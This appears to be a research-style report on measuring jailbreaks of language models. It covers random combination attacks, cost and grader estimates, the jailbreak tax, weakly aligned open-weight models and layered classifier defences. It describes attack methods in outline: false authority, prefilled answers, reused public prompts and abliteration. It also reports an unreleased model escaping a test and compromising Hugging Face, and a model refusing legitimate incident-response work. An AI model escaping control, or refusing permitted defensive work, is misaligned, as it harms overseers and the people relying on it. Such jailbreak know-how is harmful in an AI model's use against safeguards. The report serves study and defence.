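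(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is p ≈ 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of draws. With 95% confidence, then, fewer than about three in 1,000 random combinations are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, and the same holds for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If 0.3% of 100 million possible combinations worked, there would be 300,000 working jailbreaks, and an attacker choosing combinations at random would need about 330 tries on average to find one. The test cannot rule out that many, but it is not evidence that they exist, and there may be none.

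The expert's 500 failed attempts add some evidence, but they do not tighten this limit because the expert did not choose them at random. The limit also does not apply to adaptive attacks or to techniques outside the set of 67. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested, although the time required for some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Those results involved earlier models and skilled attackers with time to adapt, so they do not contradict the zeros, but they are a reason not to conclude from the zeros that no jailbreak exists.

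### What the cost estimates assume

Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They divided the money they spent testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Since they found 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini, the searches cost about $3,700 and $5,000 in total, or $3.70 and $5.00 per combination tested. Gemini was nearly five times as expensive to break, mostly because 3.5 times as many combinations worked on Grok, and partly because each combination cost more to test on Gemini.

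An average of this kind is not quite one attacker's cost, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to confirm that it is reliable before stopping. If most of the successful combinations are variations on one idea, the attacker also has fewer distinct chances than there are successful combinations. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and retests the promising ones until each has been tried on 103. They chose 103 because that many requests is usually enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. They also raised the estimated cost where successful combinations shared many ingredients. A third estimate is for an attacker who skips the quick screen and runs the full test on every combination.

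| Cost of a universal jailbreak in one domain, excluding biology | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Screening first | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 |
| Testing everything fully | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 |

No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so their cost per success could not be calculated directly. The rule of three again gives a lower limit, about $14,200. With 95% confidence, an attacker searching this way would have to spend at least that much to find a working jailbreak, if one exists.

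FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the lowest published figure, $24 for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in cyber alone. The corresponding figures in the other two estimates are $206 and $954. All three describe the same model and attacks, so the dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed attacker. The ranking of the models does not depend much on those assumptions. When Timm and colleagues varied them one at a time, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

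The launch statement also describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain tested. The full report doesn't support this. Its figure is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

All of these estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They cover the use of the target model, but not the work of collecting and rewriting 67 techniques, writing the program that assembles them, preparing test requests, or building a system to judge the answers. For someone who starts with none of this, the time required would be a bigger burden than the money. An experienced attacker might pay less, because at the expert's success rates they would usually break Grok 4.5 on the first or second attempt. Timm and colleagues therefore present the figures as a comparison of how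 hard the models are to break, not as the price any particular attacker would pay.

### Newer models

The July test came before the November models, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. FAR.AI plans to add new models to its leaderboard as they come out, but the available figures for these two come from a different kind of test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt, which may take several messages, succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%.

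These percentages resemble the 1.8% and 6.3% from random search, but the threshold for success is much lower. Gray Swan's test counts one harmful answer as a success, while FAR.AI's requires a combination to work on at least 54 of 72 requests. A model could produce a harmful answer in one attempt out of 50 without having any universal jailbreak. But an attacker who wants only one answer can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had a 1.4% chance of success, at least one of 50 would succeed about half the time.

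Other rankings suggest that the July results were not unique to FAR.AI's method, but that they may soon be out of date. In August, the security company F5 (2026) also ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. Another edition of F5's ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts a later model, Grok 4.7 High, third.

### Shared weak points

The expert's attacks worked far more often than the random ones, but both sets tended to work best on the same combinations of model and domain. Timm and colleagues averaged each set's success rates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of the five domains, which gave ten pairs of numbers. Ranking the ten cases by the random attacks' success produced nearly the same order as ranking them by the expert's, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match.

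If the red-teamer had found a different kind of weakness, the expert attacks should have succeeded in some cases where random ones failed, and the rankings would have differed. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks more effective without uncovering new weaknesses. This is useful to developers because 1,000 random combinations cost only a few thousand dollars to run and seem to show where an expert would succeed.

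The correlation shows that the same models and domains were weak against both sets of attacks, but not that both sets succeeded through the same mechanism inside the model. Both sets used the same 67 techniques and the same core strategies, so neither could reveal a weakness that lay outside them. The ten cases also differ for reasons unrelated to how techniques are combined. If a provider guards biology much more heavily than explosives, almost any two sets of attacks will do worse in biology, and their rankings will be similar.

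### Why a list of banned prompts does not help much

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can block its exact text. This works against people who copy a famous prompt, but combining techniques produces new prompts much faster than anyone can list them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, and if 6.3% of 100 million work on Grok 4.5, there are 6.3 million universal jailbreaks. If the developer blocked the 63 that the random search found, an attacker drawing combinations at random would still need about 16 attempts to find one that works. Blocking a million working combinations would raise that to only about 19. An attacker could also reword a blocked combination to avoid an exact match.

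Recognising individual augmentations is more efficient than recognising whole prompts, because each augmentation appears in about half of all combinations. A filter that reliably caught one augmentation would stop that half, and ten such filters, each for a different augmentation, would leave about one combination in 1,000. These filters would also catch requests from ordinary users, who ask models to play characters, follow odd formatting rules and read encoded text. Bugnot and colleagues point out that each part of a combined attack may look harmless by itself, so a filter that checks for one suspicious feature at a time can miss the attack.

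Timm and colleagues recommend that developers test combinations as well as single techniques, and turn each jailbreak they find into a general pattern for later tests instead of just listing it. They also recommend screening both the model's reasoning and its answers. Developers can filter answers without anticipating 100 million prompts, because every combination that works on the cooking assistant produces the same recipe, in plain text or in code.

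## Whether jailbroken answers are useful

Wei and colleagues' most elaborate attack had a 94% success rate on GPT-4, but a figure like this may not distinguish between four outcomes: the model does not refuse, it answers the question asked, the answer is specific and correct, and the answer helps someone do harm. Each outcome usually depends on the one before it, so the later ones are less common.

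Suppose a rival baker uses a jailbreak to ask the cooking assistant how long the dough for the secret bread rises. The correct answer is 18 hours, and the harm would be that the rival copies the bread.

| Reply | Does not refuse | Answers the question | Specific and correct | Helps the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gladly! Great bread needs good flour and patience." | yes | no | no | no |
| "Gladly! It rises for 4 hours." | yes | yes | no | no |
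| "18 hours", which the bakery also prints on its bags | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "18 hours", which nobody outside the bakery knew | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A grader that looks only for refusals would count all four replies as successes.

### The sceptical argument and its early evidence

Sceptics argue that simple tricks mostly produce replies like the top two. A story or paraphrase can drop a detail from the request, so the model answers a different question. A trick can also give the model extra work, such as decoding a cipher or staying in character, while it works out the answer. If either problem is common, success rates exaggerate the danger.

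In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for Scots Gaelic. GPT-4's replies were generally vacuous or incoherent. When they repeated one request whose answer the earlier paper had printed in shortened form, the full replies began much like the printed answer but never gave usable information.

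They then built a benchmark of 313 requests that major models refused. A language model grades each answer for refusal, and for how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the grader's two ratings are rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 ≈ 0.38, while a refusal scores 0.

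To check the grader, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers. Searching for stock refusal phrases, a common method at the time, overrated answers by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.01 for the new grader. The phrase search's ranking of jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the new grader's.

A low score could still mean that a model was partly unwilling to help, so the researchers ran two tests that ruled this out. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests given to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, and to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

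The same study also contains evidence against relying on this effect. On GPT-4o, only six of the 37 jailbreaks averaged above 0.3, but an attacker who picked the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged 0.95. The scores are also weak evidence about the last two outcomes. A convincing answer can be wrong, and Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

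### The jailbreak tax

Few people can judge whether an answer about weapons is correct, and a poor answer might only mean that the model knows little about the subject. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then applied eight attacks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention dangerous subjects, which triggered the model's own safety training. As a control, they reworded the same problems to mention unicorns and potions.

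They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's normal accuracy that an attack destroys:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. The PAIR attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced that accuracy by 91% (the tax), so about 8% of Llama's answers were correct.

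In one problem, two carriers were paid in kilograms of cargo, and the model had to calculate how much more one earned than the other. The correct answer was 20 kg. When the researchers changed the cargo to contraband and applied a many-shot jailbreak, the model gave a detailed calculation but divided the shipments wrongly between pay rates and answered 7 kg. The response addressed the question, so only someone who checked the arithmetic would have noticed the error.

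The largest loss of accuracy in any test was 92%, but many-shot jailbreaking usually reduced accuracy only slightly, and telling a model to disregard its instruction to refuse did not reduce it at all. The losses therefore came from particular attacks, not from the training or instructions that made the models refuse. How often an attack got an answer was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss from any attack was 26%. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones, which at the time suggested that the losses might persist as models improved.

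### Newer models lose less

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite for the company's Claude models. They applied their 28 jailbreaks, mostly ciphers, to five sets of harmless questions covering graduate-level science, biological knowledge, virology, laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model to reason and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. They did the same for the baseline.

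The table gives averages over the five question sets.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with a jailbreak | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 84% | 76% | 8% |

On all five sets, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning did better with a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. A developer who counted on jailbreaks to make answers useless would therefore lose much of that protection with each stronger model.

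There were exceptions. On the cloning questions, the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning fell from 97% to 73%. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, and some complex ciphers still substantially reduced every model's accuracy. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69 between added tokens and accuracy loss), so each technique an attacker adds to a combination may make the answer worse.

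The largest losses came when a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked as an agent, using tools and delegating parts of open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues call this result preliminary, partly because the agent often returned to plain text when told to work in cipher. The result still matters because serious misuse may resemble a long project more than a multiple-choice test.

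The main test's multiple-choice format probably makes the losses look smaller than they would be for open-ended requests. The four answer options were in plain text even when the question was in cipher, so a model that failed to decode the question could still guess. Pure guessing would get 25% of answers right on average.

Zhu and colleagues also did not retest the attacks that did the most damage in 2025. Each of their jailbreaks inserts the question into a fixed template, sometimes after encoding it, whereas PAIR has a model rewrite the prompt. Their study therefore does not show that a newer model would withstand PAIR's distortions. It is the more relevant of the two studies for low-effort jailbreaks, which are mostly templates, but it covers only one company's models.

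### How graders err

Most of the graders that Souly and colleagues examined in 2024 counted too many successes. Several studies from 2026 have found the opposite error. Researchers describe the two errors with precision, the share of flagged answers that really are successes, and recall, the share of real successes that the grader flags. Together they determine how far a reported rate is off:

reported successes / real successes = recall / precision.

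*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared graders with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it reported about 17% more successes than the humans did. Three general chat models used as graders had recall between 0.06 and 0.65, so the worst of them found less than a tenth of the real successes.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) gave eight graders the same 900 answers and instructions. They marked between 1.0% and 24.8% of the answers as compliant, compared with an estimate of 27.1% from human labels. The lowest figures came from small models, which tended to label harmful answers as evasive when the answers were framed as fiction or history. Disguising a request can therefore also mislead the grader and make a vulnerable model look safe.

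In their July test of flagship models, Timm and colleagues tried to measure more than whether the models refused. Their automated grader scores each answer on compliance, relevance to the original request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An answer counts as a successful jailbreak only if all three scores reach a threshold. To check the grader, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand, and its results agreed with their labels on 89.0%. It wrongly counted 8 of 354 failed attempts (2.3%) as successful and missed 58 of 246 successful ones (23.6%).

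The grader's errors therefore make it more likely that FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are too low than too high. Among the 400 labelled answers from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 97% of those the grader flagged were real successes, but so were 28% of those it rejected. Suppose it credits a jailbreak with 70% of requests, just below the 75% that counts as universal. If those proportions hold, the true figure is

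0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.28 ≈ 76%.

The check has two weaknesses. First, agreement between the grader and the labeller rose from 86% to 89% after reviewers looked again, without seeing the earlier verdicts, at the 84 answers on which the two had disagreed. The reviewers did not recheck the answers on which the two had agreed, so the review could only raise agreement. Second, the other 200 answers in the check came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none was a success in the final labels. Successes against those models must be rare, but the check cannot measure what share of them the grader would miss.

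It also leaves out accuracy and real-world uplift, meaning how much more a person could do with the answer than without it. The labellers, who were not weapons experts, judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct. The list of expected content came from answers by a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an answer could match the list and repeat that model's mistakes. Timm and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, and cite Zhu and colleagues as a reason not to expect poor answers to prevent harm.

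### What to ask of a reported success rate

- **What counted as success?** Bin Safi's reference grader judged that 52.0% of one set of answers were not refusals but only 16.9% complied, so the same experiment could support either headline. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts answers that people labelled "partially successful" as successes.
- **How often did the grader err in each direction?** Overall agreement can hide a useless grader when most answers are refusals. One of Bin Safi's graders agreed with the reference on 78.0% of another 900 answers without marking a single one as compliant. The reference had marked 128.
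- **Which requests did the researchers use, and how many tries did each one get?** Requests from two popular collections differed by 15 percentage points in how often the same model avoided refusing. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a comparison between mismatched rates to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.
- **Did anyone check the answers against known facts, and against the same model without a jailbreak?** If not, the rate shows that the model was willing to answer, but not how good its answers were.
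- **What could the person have done without the model?** Nikolić and colleagues point out that a web search might have given the same help. Answering this requires comparing people who have the model's answers with people who have only ordinary sources, and neither an attack success rate nor a jailbreak tax does that.

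## Why some models stay open to known jailbreaks

A weakly aligned model refuses plain harmful requests but complies when they use a known, low-effort jailbreak. The term excludes models that comply with plain harmful requests, because they have no refusal for a jailbreak to bypass. It also excludes models that yield only to attacks requiring skill or substantial resources, and every current model may be vulnerable to such attacks. The jailbreak must have been known before the model's release, so that the developer could have tested for it.

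Tests that use only plain requests cannot identify a model that is open to known jailbreaks. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers made one attempt per question and used no jailbreaks, so the report calls its figures lower bounds. The testers worded each question in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be a researcher. The last version is close to a false claim of permission, so a model that did much worse on it than on the others might be weakly aligned.

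### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests done for FAR.AI in May on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request. The researchers then tried three attacks that required little expertise.

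| Kind of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must be able to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied public jailbreak | 100% | 15 minutes | the user's message |
| False authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | the user's message and the system prompt |
| Prefilled answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes | both of these and the start of the answer |

Every attack scored at least 98% in every domain. The attack that took the least effort also needed the least access. Someone had written it for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and Struppek and colleagues reused it unchanged. Timm and colleagues rewrote most public jailbreaks for their toolkit because they assumed developers had already patched the exact wording, an assumption that would have been wrong for this prompt.

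The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, so any drop in answer quality did little to limit misuse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's capabilities in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore fits the definition closely. The published summary gives success rates but not the number of requests they are based on, and FAR.AI both designed the attacks and judged the answers. But even if the judging had been wrong by 20 percentage points, the model would still have gone from refusing everything to answering most requests.

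### Earlier tests and other open-weight models

DeepSeek's models had done badly before. In January 2025, Cisco ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on DeepSeek R1 with 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The algorithm succeeded on all 50, and the assessment cost less than $50. On OpenAI's o1, it succeeded on 13 of 50 (26%), according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*.

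R1 was less unusual than the contrast with o1 suggests. Attacks on the other four models in the test succeeded between 36% and 96% of the time, so one of those models resisted only two of the 50 requests. A model that gives way 94% of the time would fail on all 50 requests about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test cannot reliably separate the two worst models.

Cisco sells AI security products, and its post mentions one that uses a similar testing method, so it stood to gain from an alarming result. It also attacked the model with an algorithm that searches for a working prompt, rather than a trick copied from a forum. SecurityWeek also reported that several security companies had found R1 open to old jailbreaks that other developers had already addressed, which is better evidence of weak alignment.

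Later in 2025, CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, used public jailbreak prompts to test three DeepSeek models against four from the United States. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. Three of the US models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4, have no public weights, so their results may include the effect of safeguards outside the model, which could account for some of the gap.

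Open-weight models differ in how well their safeguards work. In July 2026, NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, did worse in a joint test by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. It helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the testers needed no jailbreak to get this help, Kimi K3 does not fit the definition of "weakly aligned" above for cyber tasks, because it had no refusal to bypass.

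### Narrow safety training

A model may be weakly aligned because its developer trained it mostly on plain harmful requests. Such a model can pass a test of similar requests and still have learned little about refusing them when they come with a false claim of authority. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results fit this explanation. They also fit the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training can change little beyond the first few words of an answer, since one of the three attacks supplied those words for the model.

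Models that are vulnerable to jailbreaks still seem able to identify harmful requests. In their July test, Timm and colleagues asked the models whether each request was harmful. Even in chemistry and explosives, where human experts partly disagreed, every model labeled almost every request harmful and refused it when asked plainly. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still complied when the same requests were placed inside a jailbreak.

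Changes between versions of Grok also suggest that developers may fix one subject at a time. In biology, the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. If the developer had trained the newer model to resist false authority or role-play in general, those domains should have improved too. But the improvement in biology could also have come from a new filter, which the test cannot distinguish from better training.

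Direct evidence of why a model stays open to known jailbreaks would require the developer's training data, or two versions of the model that differ only in their safety training. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have compromised R1's safety, but it compared finished models from different companies, so it could not separate the effect of those methods from the effect of a lack of effort on safety.

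### Weights that nobody can recall

When a developer replaces a model it hosts with a fixed version, users can no longer reach the old one. If the bakery has published the weights of its cooking assistant, it can publish a corrected version, but people who want the secret recipe will keep the old file, even if everyone else updates. Struppek and colleagues conclude that once someone shares a jailbreak for a model with published weights, people can misuse that version indefinitely.

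This explains why a weakness lasts, but not why a new model has it. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro after V3.2 and could have included the public jailbreak in its training or tests. Struppek and colleagues also attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API, where DeepSeek could have patched the model or blocked the prompt.

People who run a model's weights themselves may not need a jailbreak, because they can remove the safety training, a process often called abliteration. NIST reported a fairly good result for GLM-5.2 but warned that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreak prompts. Training against jailbreaks still helps when people use the model through someone else's service or lack the skill to modify it.

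Hosting a large model takes hardware and expertise, but it is getting easier. *The safety penalty*, a post by Cisco's threat-intelligence team, Talos, lists commercial services that host models supplied by customers and add no refusals. It also points out that attackers can often skip abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove refusals, by choosing a model that already refuses little.

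### Missing safeguard layers

A bare model has only its own refusals to prevent a harmful answer, so one jailbreak that gets past them is enough. Timm and colleagues say providers of hosted models usually add independent checks. DeepSeek may have had some checks in May, but if so, they did not stop the three attacks on its official service.

Sharma and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that layers matter. They found that adding Anthropic's original classifiers greatly raised the share of jailbreak attempts that the same model refused. Comparing subjects on Gemini 3.1 Pro gives rougher evidence. Google's interface blocked nearly all plain biology requests but no plain cyber requests, and random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in at least one other domain but none in biology. Part of that difference may be measurement error, since FAR.AI's grader missed 34% of real successes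 in biology and 11% in cyber.

A request to a well-defended service can pass through several checks:

1. **Input classifier.** A separate model reads the prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. Timm and colleagues recommend that it understand common encodings, structured data and text in images. It should also read earlier messages, because a user can spread a harmful request over several turns.
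2. **Reasoning monitor.** Another model reads the text that the main model produces before answering. If the user asked for an answer in code, this text may still describe the plan in plain language. Users also have no need to dictate its style, so developers can train for safety there with less conflict from instruction-following.
3. **Probe of internal activity.** A linear probe takes the list of numbers x that represents the model's activity and calculates a score, w · x + b, where training has set the weights w and the constant b. A score above a threshold suggests that a harmful answer is under way. The calculation is cheap because the model has already produced x. Disguising the text also helps less if the model still represents the meaning.
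4. **Output classifier.** This can stop a harmful answer partway even if the prompt got past the input check, provided that it can read the answer.
5. **Account-level action.** The provider can connect requests over time and limit or ban users who keep triggering the other checks. It can also reserve a model for people it has vetted.

Account-level action changes the arithmetic of repeated attempts. About 6.3% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so an attacker who can try 46 of them has about a 95% chance of finding one. If a provider banned the attacker after five combinations, the chance would fall to

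1 − (1 − 0.063)⁵ ≈ 28%.

Banning users works only if new accounts are hard to get, because an attacker with many accounts could start again. Banned users can also switch to other models. Cisco Talos reports that state-sponsored actors banned from frontier services moved to models they host themselves.

### What Anthropic's layers achieve and cost

The original Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used it to generate training examples, so they can change the list and retrain the classifiers when a new threat appears. They also trained the classifiers on large amounts of harmless text to reduce false alarms. The output classifier blocks many common universal jailbreaks, including many-shot attacks, while the input classifier catches prompts written to get around the output classifier.

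An output classifier that checks only the model's answer can miss answers that are harmful only in context. If a user asks how long the dough for the secret bread rises, the answer "18 hours" looks harmless by itself. The newer system, by Cunningham and colleagues, uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation and so can detect that it gives away part of the recipe.

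Reading every exchange in full is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. Suppose that the expensive classifier costs 100 units per exchange, the cheap one costs 1.5, and the cheap one passes on 1% of exchanges. The average cost is then

1.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.5 units,

which is 40 times less than running the expensive classifier on everything. These numbers are invented, but the real system achieved the same fortyfold saving with its cascade and probes. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms, because the second stage will clear most of them. It cannot afford to miss many attacks, because the second stage never sees what the first lets through.

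| | Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Successor (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | separate input and output classifiers | exchange classifiers in two stages, plus linear probes |
| Measured benefit | refusals of jailbreak attempts rose from 14% to over 95% | in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, none got all eight target answers in the detail of an unguarded model |
| False refusals | 0.38 percentage points more refusals in ordinary traffic | 0.05% of ordinary traffic refused |
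| Compute cost | 23.7% more than the model alone | 40 times less than a plain exchange classifier |

The cost figures have different baselines, so they do not mean that the successor costs a fortieth of the 2025 system. The benefits were also measured in different tests. In the successor's test, an attack that extracted seven of the eight target answers would not count as a success, although seven might be enough to do harm.

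False refusals matter even at these rates because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them are attempts at serious misuse, and the classifier catches 95. If it also blocks 0.38% of the harmless exchanges, or about 3,800, only 2.4% of its blocks are correct. The newer classifier, at 0.05%, would block about 500 harmless exchanges and 16% of its blocks would be correct, so most of the people it blocked would still have done nothing wrong.

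### Weak incentives

Safeguards take computing power and engineering time and lose a developer customers, while much of the harm from a jailbreak falls on other people. The developer may therefore leave a known weakness open even when it could fix it. Timm and colleagues say that the developers of the models they broke could have prevented the failures with published methods that competitors already use. But the strongest safeguards they tested seem to have taken more than a year of work. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July.

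Over-refusal is a particular problem in computer security, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 real examples and described how models refuse authorised defensive work when its wording resembles an attack. Cisco Talos uses "safety penalty" for the friction defenders face when guardrails meant for the general public block legitimate work, such as analysing malicious code.

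Talos gives an example from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Talos belongs to a company that sells security products, and one case cannot show how often this happens. But it does show that a refusal can cause harm and lead a customer to switch to a model with fewer restrictions.

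Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, and suggests a gateway that sends refused requests to an unrestricted model. If many customers did this, a stricter developer would lose business while other models answered the same requests. The gateway is meant to get honest defenders the answers they need, but malicious users can set one up too.

A model that accepts every claim to be a defender will also help attackers who lie about their role. In August 2026, Talos reported on prompts that real attackers had used and found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time the attackers simply said they had permission, often by claiming to be testing security, and the model complied, according to IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*. But a model that rejects such claims refuses real defenders. Providers can avoid some of this conflict by checking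 users' roles outside the conversation, though this takes time and excludes people who cannot prove what they do.

Governments have so far been uneven in giving developers incentives to fix jailbreaks. In June 2026 the United States put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, at least partly because of a report that users could bypass their guardrails, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Such a penalty gives developers a strong reason to prevent jailbreaks but little reason to avoid over-refusal. NIST can publish guidelines on resisting jailbreaks but cannot make them binding, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, so developers can ignore them unless customers or another law require compliance.

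In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also reward safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is his own account, and the strategy also benefits his company. He acknowledges that commercial pressure can also discourage safety.

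Incentives have the least direct evidence of the four explanations. Refusals do have real downsides for defenders, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek left the V3.2 jailbreak open because of them. The company may have given safety a low priority or failed to test the prompt. Missing layers explain more directly why the attack worked on DeepSeek's own service, and narrow training explains why the model depended so heavily on those layers.

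### Successes against better-defended models

Strong safeguards reduce successful attacks but don't eliminate them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. A later revision of the June study added Fable 5.1. An open-weight model without safety training wrote the attacks, so no human expert had to steer them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that it was.

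| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: the attacker tries several prompts and develops the promising ones | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt after each refusal | 7.7% (incomplete run) | 4.7% (incomplete run) | not run |
| One persuasive rewriting, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

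FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 among its 1,500 attacks. Franco's results are consistent with this because Franco counted individual harmful answers. Tree search writes new prompts for each request, so it can succeed hundreds of times without finding one prompt that works on 54 of a domain's 72 requests. FAR.AI also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Its static attacks are most similar to those in the last row of the table, where Franco made about 47,000 attempts against each model and almost all failed.

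The tests also covered different subjects. Franco's ten categories ranged from insults and misinformation to cyberattacks, while FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks. An average across many subjects can hide strong protection in one of them. For Fable 5, tree search and persuasion together succeeded on 2.7% of attempts overall but only 0.3% in cybersecurity. Such averaging does not explain the results for Opus 4.8, where these attacks succeeded more often in cybersecurity (9.2%) than overall (5.8%).

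It is less clear how much the layers around the models affected Franco's results. The study does not simulate a production system's filters and monitoring, which would further reduce successful jailbreaks. But it accessed the models through a hosted gateway, and Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of attempts. Franco interprets these as the model declining to engage, but a block by the provider could look the same.

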